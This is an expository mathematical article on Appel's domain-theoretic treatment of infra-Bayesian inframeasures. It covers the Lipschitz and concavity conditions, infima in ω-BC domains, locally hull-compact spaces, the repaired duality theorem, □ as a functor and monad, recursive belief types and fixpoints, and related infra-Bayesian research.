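Each element of the countable basis for inframeasures comes from a finite list of simple payoff functions, with a rational lower bound on the value of each. The element is the least informative inframeasure that satisfies these bounds.

The alternative of mapping x to the greatest point of P below it would require P to contain suprema of arbitrary subsets, but the pointwise maximum of two concave functionals need not be concave.

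### The definition and its Lipschitz constant

Appel's domain-theoretic definition keeps two of the original conditions, concavity and ψ(0) ≥ 0. It replaces monotonicity with Scott-continuity, which includes it, and requires ψ to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that the Lipschitz condition holds with λ = 1. Allowing any finite λ, as the original definition did, would violate the Retraction Theorem's condition on infima. A one-point space is enough to see why. There a payoff function is a single number x, and an inframeasure is a function of x. For each a between 0 and 1, excluding 0, take

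ψₐ(x) = min(1, (x + a)/(2√a)).

Each ψₐ is concave and has Lipschitz constant 1/(2√a). The infimum of the family at x is √x, which the function with a = x attains. The slope of √x at 0 is infinite, so √x has no Lipschitz constant. But if all functions in a family are 1-Lipschitz, their infimum is too.

Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 excludes some functionals that the usual rescaling produces, as the ticket machine from the first section shows. Suppose blank tickets pay ½ instead of 1. After the update, the agent's two a-measures are mass 0.2 with b = 0.4 and mass 0.6 with b = 0.2. A payoff of 0 on every coloured ticket is worth 0.2, and a payoff of 1 is worth 0.6, so the usual rescaling subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.4. A payoff of 0.1 on every coloured ticket is worth 0.26 before rescaling and 0.15 after. Raising the payoff from 0 to 0.1 thus raises the rescaled value by 0.15, so the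 rescaled functional is not 1-Lipschitz and lies outside Appel's domain. Appel suggests that a better normalisation might send 0 to 0 and scale the Lipschitz constant to 1, which here means subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. A sure payoff of 1 is then worth only two thirds, but the ranking of options stays the same.

### Infinite infima

Theorem 4 states that the inframeasures over X form an ω-BC domain. Directed suprema are easy, since one can compute them pointwise and the result still satisfies all the conditions. Infima are harder, because the pointwise infimum of infinitely many Scott-continuous functions need not be Scott-continuous. For example, on the interval [0,1], let fₙ be 0 up to ½ − 1/n and 1 beyond it. Every fₙ is 1 at ½, so the pointwise infimum is 1 there, but it is 0 at every smaller number. It is not Scott-continuous, because its value at ½ is not the supremum of its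 values at smaller numbers. The greatest Scott-continuous function below all the fₙ is 0 up to and including ½ and 1 beyond it.

Lemma 3 gives the general formula:

(⊓F)(x) = ⊔ { inf { f(x′) : f ∈ F } : x′ ≪ x }.

One takes the pointwise infimum at each approximant of x, then the supremum of the results. The approximants of ½ are the numbers below ½, where the infimum is 0, so the supremum is also 0.

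This correction can change what an agent is able to believe. Consider a program that either returns a natural number or runs forever, and the family of inframeasures "certainly 0", "certainly 1", "certainly 2" and so on. Each of them gives the value 1 to the payoff that is 1 if the program returns any number and 0 if it runs forever. This payoff is the supremum, over k, of the payoffs for returning a number up to k, and "certainly k+1" gives the k-th of these the value 0. By Lemma 3, the infimum of the family therefore gives the original payoff the value 0. This infimum is certainty of ⊥, the outcome in which the program runs forever. So an agent that knows only that the program returns some number must also allow for it never stopping.

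### Concavity and locally hull-compact spaces

Appel's proof that an infimum is concave uses Lemma 7, which shows that mixtures preserve approximation. If g ≪ f and g′ ≪ f′, then pg + (1 − p)g′ ≪ pf + (1 − p)f′ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Lemma 3 gives the infimum's values at f and f′ in terms of approximants g and g′. Because each inframeasure is concave, the estimate at g and g′ extends to pg + (1 − p)g′. By Lemma 7, this mixture approximates pf + (1 − p)f′, so it counts towards the infimum's value there.

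Appel could not prove the lemma from local compactness alone and introduced a condition that Appel had not come across before, called locally hull-compact (LHC). A space is LHC if it has a base of open sets, closed under finite intersections, and a rule K that assigns each basic set U a compact "hull" K(U) containing U. If one basic set contains another, its hull must contain the other's hull. For every point x in an open set O, some basic set containing x must have its hull inside O. In a compact Polish space, K(U) can be the closure of U. In an ω-BC domain, a basic set consists of the points that a given point approximates, and its hull consists of everything above the set's infimum.

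The proof of Lemma 7 replaces g and g′ by finite collections of steps. Where a step of height q on U overlaps one of height q′ on U′, the mixture has height pq + (1 − p)q′. The hull of U ∩ U′ is compact and lies inside both K(U) and K(U′), so f exceeds q and f′ exceeds q′ throughout the hull. The compactness argument from Theorem 2 then applies. The proof uses LHC only here.

A small example shows that local compactness is not enough, though Appel thought it might be. Let X consist of ⊥, two incomparable points a and b above it, and infinitely many mutually incomparable points 0, 1, 2, … above both a and b. This X is a domain with a countable basis, but not a BC-domain, since a and b have upper bounds but no least one. Let F be the infimum, by Lemma 3, of the earlier family "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and so on. The payoff that is 1 on a and everything above it, and 0 elsewhere, has the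 value 1 under F, and so does the corresponding payoff for b. The equal mixture of these two payoffs is ½ on a and on b, and 1 on every number. It is also the limit from below of payoffs raised from ½ to 1 on one number after another. Every approximant is therefore at most ½ on all but finitely many numbers, and F gives the mixture the value ½, whereas concavity would require 1. So without LHC, an infimum of inframeasures over X need not be an inframeasure, and the Retraction Theorem no longer applies.

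The example fails because X is not coherent. The points at or above a form a compact set, and so do the points at or above b, but their intersection is the infinite set of numbers, which is not compact. On sober spaces, which include all domains and all Hausdorff spaces, LHC is equivalent to local compactness plus coherence. The proof uses the fact that, in a sober space, a downward-directed family of compact saturated sets (sets that are intersections of open sets) has a compact intersection.

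Suppose the space is locally compact and coherent. Then the intersection of any non-empty family of compact saturated sets is compact, so we can define K(U) as the smallest compact saturated set that contains U. Local compactness ensures that K(U) lies inside O when U is small enough.

Conversely, suppose the space is LHC, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be compact saturated sets inside open sets O₁ and O₂. Finitely many basic sets Uᵢ cover Q₁ with their hulls inside O₁, and finitely many Vⱼ cover Q₂ with their hulls inside O₂. The union of the hulls of the intersections Uᵢ ∩ Vⱼ is a compact set that contains Q₁ ∩ Q₂ and lies inside O₁ ∩ O₂. Shrinking O₁ and O₂ yields a downward-directed family of such sets. The intersection of their saturations is Q₁ ∩ Q₂, which is therefore compact.

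Sober spaces that are compact, locally compact and coherent are called stably compact. Appel's theorem therefore covers the second-countable stably compact spaces, which include the compact Polish spaces and the ω-BC domains.

### Narrower classes of inframeasures

Theorem 5 shows that many additional conditions survive directed suprema and infima. By the Retraction Theorem, each of the following classes is then an ω-BC domain of its own:

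| Class | Condition on ψ | Holds if every a-measure has |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | ψ(af) = aψ(f) | b = 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | ψ(1 − af) = 1 − a + aψ(1 − f) | mass + b = 1 |
| C-additive | ψ(f + c) = ψ(f) + c | mass 1 |
| Crisp | ψ(af + c) = aψ(f) + c | mass 1 and b = 0 |

Here a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant. In Appel's statement of the theorem, the cohomogeneous condition mistakenly ends in ψ(f), while the proof uses ψ(1 − f). The updated a-measures of the original ticket machine, 0.2 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, are an example of this class. The theorem also covers the conditions ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1, which define infradistributions, and the condition that the value of every constant payoff equals that constant.

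Appel left the question open for one class, the sharp infradistributions. These express complete uncertainty over a compact set C, so ψ(f) is the minimum of f on C. In a compact Hausdorff space, the infimum of a family of them corresponds to the smallest compact set containing every C. Appel did not know what happens in general, because intersections of compact sets need not be compact and such a smallest set may not exist.

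For the sober spaces in Theorem 4, stable compactness ensures that the infimum of the family is sharp. We can assume that the sets C are saturated, since saturating them does not change any minimum. There is then a smallest compact saturated set Q containing all of them, and complete uncertainty over Q lies below every member of the family. To see that it is the infimum, suppose the formula in Lemma 3 gives f a value above t. Then some g ≪ f exceeds t on all the sets C. Because g approximates f, some compact saturated set contains every point where g exceeds t and lies within the set where f exceeds t. This compact set contains every C and therefore Q, so f exceeds t on Q. Directed suprema correspond to intersections of shrinking compact sets and are also sharp, so the sharp infradistributions also form an ω-BC domain.

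### Functionals and sets of a-measures again

The domain-theoretic definition uses only functionals. Whether they still describe sets of a-measures depends on Appel's earlier duality theorem for Polish spaces. About a year after the domain theory posts, Appel reported that the theorem's proof was invalid.

The functional ψ(f) = lim inf f(n), which assigns each bounded sequence its smallest limit point, illustrates the problem. It is monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, and ψ(0) = 0, but no set of a-measures produces it. To see why, let f equal c on all numbers greater than n and 0 elsewhere, so that ψ(f) = c. Any a-measure (m, b) in such a set would have to satisfy m(f) + b ≥ c for every n. As n grows, the mass that m places beyond n shrinks to 0, so b must be at least c. No finite b satisfies this for every c, so no a-measure can belong to the set.

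The broken proof used the Hahn–Banach theorem to separate convex sets, but with the wrong topology on the payoff functions. The missing condition is continuity from above, which requires that when continuous payoff functions decrease to a continuous function f, their values under ψ decrease to ψ(f). The lim inf functional violates it, because the payoffs with c = 1 decrease to 0 as n grows while their values stay at 1. In Appel's repaired theorem, a functional with the other properties comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it is continuous from above. Appel did not publish the 115 pages of proofs with the post but offers them on request.

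The infimum in this condition has to be pointwise. Appel's wording also allows the greatest *continuous* function below the family, but then even certainty of the point 0 in [0,1] would fail the condition. Ever narrower spikes of height 1 at 0 have the constant 0 as their greatest continuous lower bound, but each spike has expected value 1 under that certainty.

On a compact Polish space, the extra condition holds automatically, because continuous functions that decrease to a continuous limit converge uniformly by Dini's theorem, and a 1-Lipschitz functional preserves uniform limits. The error therefore does not affect the compact Polish spaces in Theorem 4. Theorem 1 is also unaffected, because its proof starts from a set of a-measures.

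Domains are compact, but only the one-point domain is Hausdorff, so the others need a separate argument. In April 2022 Appel adapted Walter Roth's Hahn–Banach theorem for cones to show that if a convex functional lies above a concave Scott-continuous functional ψ, an affine Scott-continuous functional fits between them. To recover ψ at a payoff function f, the proof uses the convex functional that equals ψ(f) on every payoff function at or below f and ∞ on all others. The affine functional in between must then equal ψ at f. So every inframeasure over an ω-BC domain is the minimum of the affine functionals above it, which serve as the a-measures.

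The posts do not prove a full converse for domains, which would describe which sets of a-measures yield an inframeasure. Not all sets do. For example, the pointwise infimum of the family "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and so on is not Scott-continuous. Over Polish spaces, Appel's repaired theory requires that, for every bound on b, the set of minimal a-measures that respect the bound has a compact closure.

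## Recursive types and programs built with inframeasures

For every ω-BC domain D, the inframeasures over D form another ω-BC domain, which Appel writes □D. Before □ can appear in a type equation, it must also act on functions. Given a program g from D to E, □ should produce a function from □D to □E that turns uncertainty about g's input into uncertainty about its output.

### □ as a type constructor

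Appel uses the pushforward along g, written g∗:

(g∗ψ)(f) = ψ(f∘g).

Here f is a payoff function on E, and f∘g is the payoff function on D that applies f to the output of g. For example, suppose the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and g prints "win" on heads and "lose" on tails. A payoff of 1 for "win" then becomes a payoff of 1 for heads, which has a worst-case expected value of 0.4.

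Proposition 7 states that □, with this action on functions, is a functor. That is, g∗ is a Scott-continuous function from □D to □E, the identity on D becomes the identity on □D, and pushing forward along h∘g is the same as pushing forward along g and then along h. Most of the proof shows that g∗ψ inherits the properties of ψ. For instance, f∘g and f′∘g never differ by more than f and f′ do, so g∗ψ is 1-Lipschitz if ψ is. Appel leaves the narrower classes to the reader, but one line proves the crisp infradistribution case: ψ((af + c)∘g) = ψ(a(f∘g) + c) = aψ(f∘g) + c.

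Proposition 8 adds local continuity. For a directed set G of functions from D to E,

ψ(f∘⊔G) = ψ(⊔ (f∘g)) = ⊔ ψ(f∘g),

where the last two suprema run over all g in G. The first step holds because payoff functions are Scott-continuous, and the second because inframeasures are.

These two propositions allow us to apply □ to each stage in the construction of a bilimit. Each stage has an inclusion e into the next and a map p back, where p∘e is the identity and e∘p lies below the identity. Since □ preserves composition, identities and order, the induced maps e∗ and p∗ satisfy the same two conditions, so the inframeasures over one stage embed in those over the next.

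The other type constructors must also produce ω-BC domains when applied to ω-BC domains. Proposition 9 covers lifting, two kinds of sum, two kinds of product, two kinds of function space, and bilimits. Most of this was already in Samson Abramsky and Achim Jung's domain theory textbook. Appel supplies the rest, mainly a countable basis for [D → E], which he builds from step functions much as in Theorem 2.

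A theorem in the same textbook then shows that every equation built from these constructors has a least solution, which embeds in all the others. The theorem also covers systems of equations, such as Appel's example D ≅ [D → D] + E and E ≅ [E × E → D] × 2, where 2 is the domain with two points. These equations can now include □ anywhere. In A ≅ [A → □Bool], for example, a point of A is an agent that reads another agent of the same type and answers yes or no with some uncertainty. This equation needs a category with both function spaces and uncertainty. In 2021, no known category of continuous domains had both function spaces and ordinary probability, although some categories of more general spaces did.

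A solution can be trivial. If □ stands for crisp infradistributions, the construction for D ≅ □D yields only a single point, because there is only one crisp infradistribution over a one-point type. With general inframeasures, the construction yields more than one point, because b can vary even when there is only one outcome.

### A process that emits bits

The recursive type P ≅ □(Bool × P) again uses crisp infradistributions. A point of P is an uncertain process that emits a bit and then continues as another such process. Bool contains 0, 1 and ⊥, where ⊥ represents a bit that never arrives. This example follows the method in the posts but is not Appel's own.

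The first stage is a single point, which gives no information about the process. The second stage, □Bool, describes the first bit. One of its points is the range "1 with a chance between ⅓ and ⅔, otherwise 0". Another is the weaker statement "0 with a chance of at least ⅓", which allows for no bit arriving. The third stage, □(Bool × □Bool), describes the first bit together with the state of knowledge about the second. Each later stage adds one more bit.

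The type P can record when a choice is made, and both of the following processes are points of P. In the first, an opponent picks a new probability between ⅓ and ⅔ before every bit, and the bit is 1 with that probability. A prize of 1 for two equal bits is then worth ⅓, because after either first bit the opponent can reduce the chance of a repeat to ⅓. In the second, the opponent picks one probability p from the same range at the start and keeps it, so the two bits agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least ½.

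Beliefs about strings, the points of □(strings), hold less information than the points of P. Suppose the first bit is certainly 0 and nothing is known about the second. The opponent may choose the second bit before the first appears or afterwards, and the timing makes no difference to bets on the finished string. It does matter if someone sees the state of the process after the first bit, guesses the second, and wins 1 if correct. This bet is worth 1 if the opponent has already chosen and 0 if not. Payoffs in P can depend on the state that remains, so the two processes are different points of P.

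### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose that S in B ≅ □(S × B) is a type of states of the world. Then a point of B is a belief about the world and about a second agent's belief, which is also a point of B. The second stage of the construction contains beliefs about S alone. The third contains joint beliefs about S and another agent's beliefs about S, and the limit covers beliefs of every order.

The information order restricts what such beliefs can express. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob's belief is ⊥, meaning he knows nothing. She then values any payoff function f at f(⊥). Since f never falls as Bob's belief becomes more informative, f(⊥) is also the lowest value of f over all beliefs Bob might have. Ann's certainty that Bob knows nothing is therefore the same point as her knowing nothing about Bob. She can value a bet that Bob gives rain a worst-case probability above ½, but the opposite bet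 is not a payoff function in this theory, because it could pay less if Bob learned more.

Over any type with a bottom element ⊥, the least crisp infradistribution is also the functional f ↦ f(⊥). This functional is crisp, and any crisp infradistribution ψ satisfies ψ(f) ≥ f(⊥), because ψ gives each constant its own value and f is never below the constant f(⊥). Complete ignorance about a program's result therefore coincides with certainty that the program never returns one. General inframeasures need not preserve constants, so their least element is instead f ↦ min(0, f(⊥)).

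### Running one uncertain step after another

Appel added to the post, after a conjecture by Daniel Filan, that □ is also a monad. Haskell programmers use monads to chain steps that have some effect besides returning a value, and here the effect is uncertainty. A monad has two operations:

- unit(x)(f) = f(x), which turns a point x into certainty of x;
- bind(ψ, K)(f) = ψ(λx. K(x)(f)), which draws x from ψ and then continues with the uncertain step K(x).

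The notation λx. K(x)(f) means the function that sends x to K(x)(f). To value a payoff, bind first computes the worst-case value of the second step for each x, then uses these values as the payoffs of the first step. This calculation gave the value ⅓ for two equal bits.

The monad laws follow by substitution. Binding unit(x) to K gives K(x), and binding ψ to unit gives ψ. Both ways of grouping the chain ψ, K, L send f to ψ(λx. K(x)(λy. L(y)(f))).

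However, the order of the steps matters, which it would not with two ordinary probability distributions. Suppose one step tosses a fair coin, an opponent picks heads or tails in the other, and the prize is 1 if the two match. If the coin is tossed first, the opponent sees it and the prize is worth 0. If the opponent picks first, the prize is worth ½. In 2022 Appel defined a symmetric product for crisp infradistributions, in which neither result may influence the other, and it gives ½ here.

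Appel also asked which spaces X have a natural "average" for inframeasures, meaning a function from □X to X that fits the monad. For compact metrizable spaces, and for inframeasures with payoffs between 0 and 1 whose a-measures have mass + b ≤ 1, these are the spaces that have a top point and compatible operations for mixing points and taking infima. Compatible means that mixing two sets and then taking the infimum gives the same point as mixing their infima. The interval [0,1] qualifies. For example, an equal mixture of the sets {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 1} is {0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8}, and its minimum, 0.3, is halfway between the original sets' minima, 0.2 and 0.4.

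### Loops

With bind, one can write recursive programs and look for their least fixpoints. The examples below do not come from the posts. Their fixpoints exist by the general theorem about Scott-continuous functions, once □D is known to be a domain.

Suppose a loop stops in each round with a chance p between ⅓ and ⅔, which an opponent picks anew every time. Its result is either "done" or ⊥. A crisp infradistribution over these two points is determined by one number x, the worst-case chance of "done", and the loop's definition becomes

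x = min (p + (1 − p)x) = ⅓ + ⅔x.

Starting from x = 0, repeated substitution gives ⅓, then 5/9, then 19/27. After n rounds the value is 1 − (⅔)ⁿ, which tends to 1, the equation's only solution. The loop therefore stops with probability 1, even in the worst case.

Suppose the agent now earns 1 for every round the loop runs. This payoff is guaranteed within the round, so it enters as b. The worst case is now a fast loop instead of a slow one, with p = ⅔, and the equation is y = 1 + ⅓y. The values 0, 1, 4/3 and 13/9 approach 3/2. Since payoffs may be infinite, ∞ is also a solution, but the least fixpoint, 3/2, is the right one because an agent that counted on ∞ would be badly wrong.

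If p may be as low as 0, the first equation becomes x = x, and every number in [0,1] solves it. The least fixpoint is 0, which is again correct, because the opponent can keep the loop running forever. The least fixpoint is still 0 if p must be positive but can be arbitrarily small. The opponent can then choose chances whose sum over all rounds is below any given positive number, and the probability of ever stopping is at most that sum.

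### A program that contradicts itself

As an ordinary program over Bool, the definition b = not b has only the solution ⊥, since the program calls itself forever. Over □Bool, ⊥ is still the least solution, but there are others. A fair coin solves the equation because swapping true and false leaves it unchanged. Complete ignorance between true and false is also a solution, as is any range of probabilities symmetric around ½.

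⊥ is the right answer for a program, but it looks less helpful for an agent predicting an action that will be the opposite of whatever it predicts. The agent will do one thing or the other, so ignorance about which one describes its situation better than certainty that it will not act. The theory can represent this ignorance, but does not select it as the agent's belief.

Whether the least fixpoint selects it depends on the space. In 2022 Appel defined an operator that takes a function K from a compact space X to □X, starts from complete ignorance over X and applies K repeatedly. On the two-point space of true and false, with no ⊥, negation leaves complete ignorance unchanged, so the operator returns complete ignorance. Appel also wrote that for a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, the operator returns that distribution. Negation is a counterexample, because its only stationary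 distribution is the fair coin, but the chain alternates between true and false forever and doesn't converge to it. For finite chains, the statement holds if the chain converges to the stationary distribution from every starting point.

Some self-referential definitions have a single solution. Suppose Ann believes that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.7 and that Bob's belief is the same as hers, including the part about the other agent. This defines a point of B in terms of itself. Starting from ⊥, each application of the definition fixes one more order of belief, and exactly one point satisfies the definition. By contrast, applying the definition b = not b to ⊥ adds no information. So the existence of B allows an agent to have beliefs about agents of its own kind, but how much information a particular definition gives the agent has to be worked out case by case.

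### From mathematics to code

The posts contain no code. Besides a countable basis, an implementation would need a way to list which basis elements approximate which others and a way to compute the minima.

Commenters under the post discussed how this might look in Haskell. One defined a type of number that a program can only test for being greater than a given ordinary number. The test succeeds if the number is greater and raises an error otherwise. Unless the program catches the error, it can learn only that the number exceeds certain bounds, which is exactly the kind of observation the Scott topology allows.

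The same commenter was unsure whether Haskell's types could enforce concavity and the Lipschitz condition. Others pointed to Coq, where one can define the subtype of values that have a given property, and to Agda's cubical type theory, which gives the unit interval a special role. A simpler approach for many purposes is a library that lets users build inframeasures only from unit, bind, probabilistic mixtures and finite minima, since all the results then satisfy the conditions automatically. Another commenter suggested following Jared Tobin's earlier Haskell work, which represents ordinary probability distributions as functionals.

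Functionals also take less computation than sets of distributions. Suppose the process that emits bits runs for five rounds, and the opponent chooses between two probabilities in each round. The choice may depend on the bits so far, so the opponent has a choice to make at each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories. A list of all the opponent's strategies would have 2³¹ entries, about two billion, whereas working backwards with bind requires computing 31 minima.

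### Use in later work

Appel's 2022 results build on the domain theory most directly, using the duality theorem for domains and the fixpoint operator. Most other infra-Bayesian work has used simpler spaces.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, works with finite sets, so it does not need types with a bottom or limits of infinite chains, although it may at first seem to need uncertainty over unfinished computations. Its hypotheses range over pairs of a physical state and an assignment of results to computations. A "bridge transform" then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. The transform depends on worst-case uncertainty, because with a single probability distribution it would imply that practically every program is always running.

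The choice of spaces matters in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a project that Kosoy advised. It develops a formal language for hypotheses so that an agent can give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any type X, the language also has a type of predicates on X, which a model interprets as the infra-Bayesian beliefs over X, and repeating this step gives predicates about predicates. Compact Polish spaces with continuous maps were the natural candidates for the models, but conjunction, which intersects two sets of measures, is not continuous there. For example, when two distinct points converge to the same third point, certainty of one contradicts certainty of the other until the limit, where the two agree.

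The project tried several repairs. Allowing discontinuous maps makes conjunction a permitted map, but pulling a predicate back along two maps in turn may then give a different result from pulling it back along their composition. A modified class of predicates makes conjunction continuous, but conjunction can still stretch distances more than the category allows. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* ends without a working higher-order semantics and recommends first-order logic over finite sets, which covers all its examples. It does not consider ω-BC domains.

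Domains would solve the problem with conjunction. Intersection is the supremum in the information order, and with a top element added for contradictions, taking the supremum of two points is always Scott-continuous. The two moving points don't violate this continuity because their beliefs do not form a directed set.

ω-BC domains with all Scott-continuous functions cannot serve as models for the logic as it stands, because some pullbacks do not exist. Let g map every natural number to "done" and ⊥ to ⊥. The pullback of "certainly done" along g should be the least informative belief that guarantees some number. It would have to lie below "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and so on, since each of these guarantees a number. But their infimum is certainty of ⊥, which guarantees nothing, so no such belief exists.

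Kosoy has also sketched a language for hypotheses about computations, using automata that read programs as trees or graphs. Its infra-Bayesian version relies on □ being a monad. However, the automata's states form plain sets, and Kosoy suggests compact Polish spaces, rather than domains, as an alternative. David Jaz Myers found an error in the section on combining automata, and Kosoy had no working replacement.

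Kosoy had meanwhile turned to learning theory. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, she reported working mostly on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits. These bounds limit how much a learner loses while it finds out which of several options is best. She had made little progress on the open problems of physicalism but had found no new flaws in it. She was still recruiting for the wider programme in January 2026, when she invited applications for a mentorship at the research fellowship PIBBSS.
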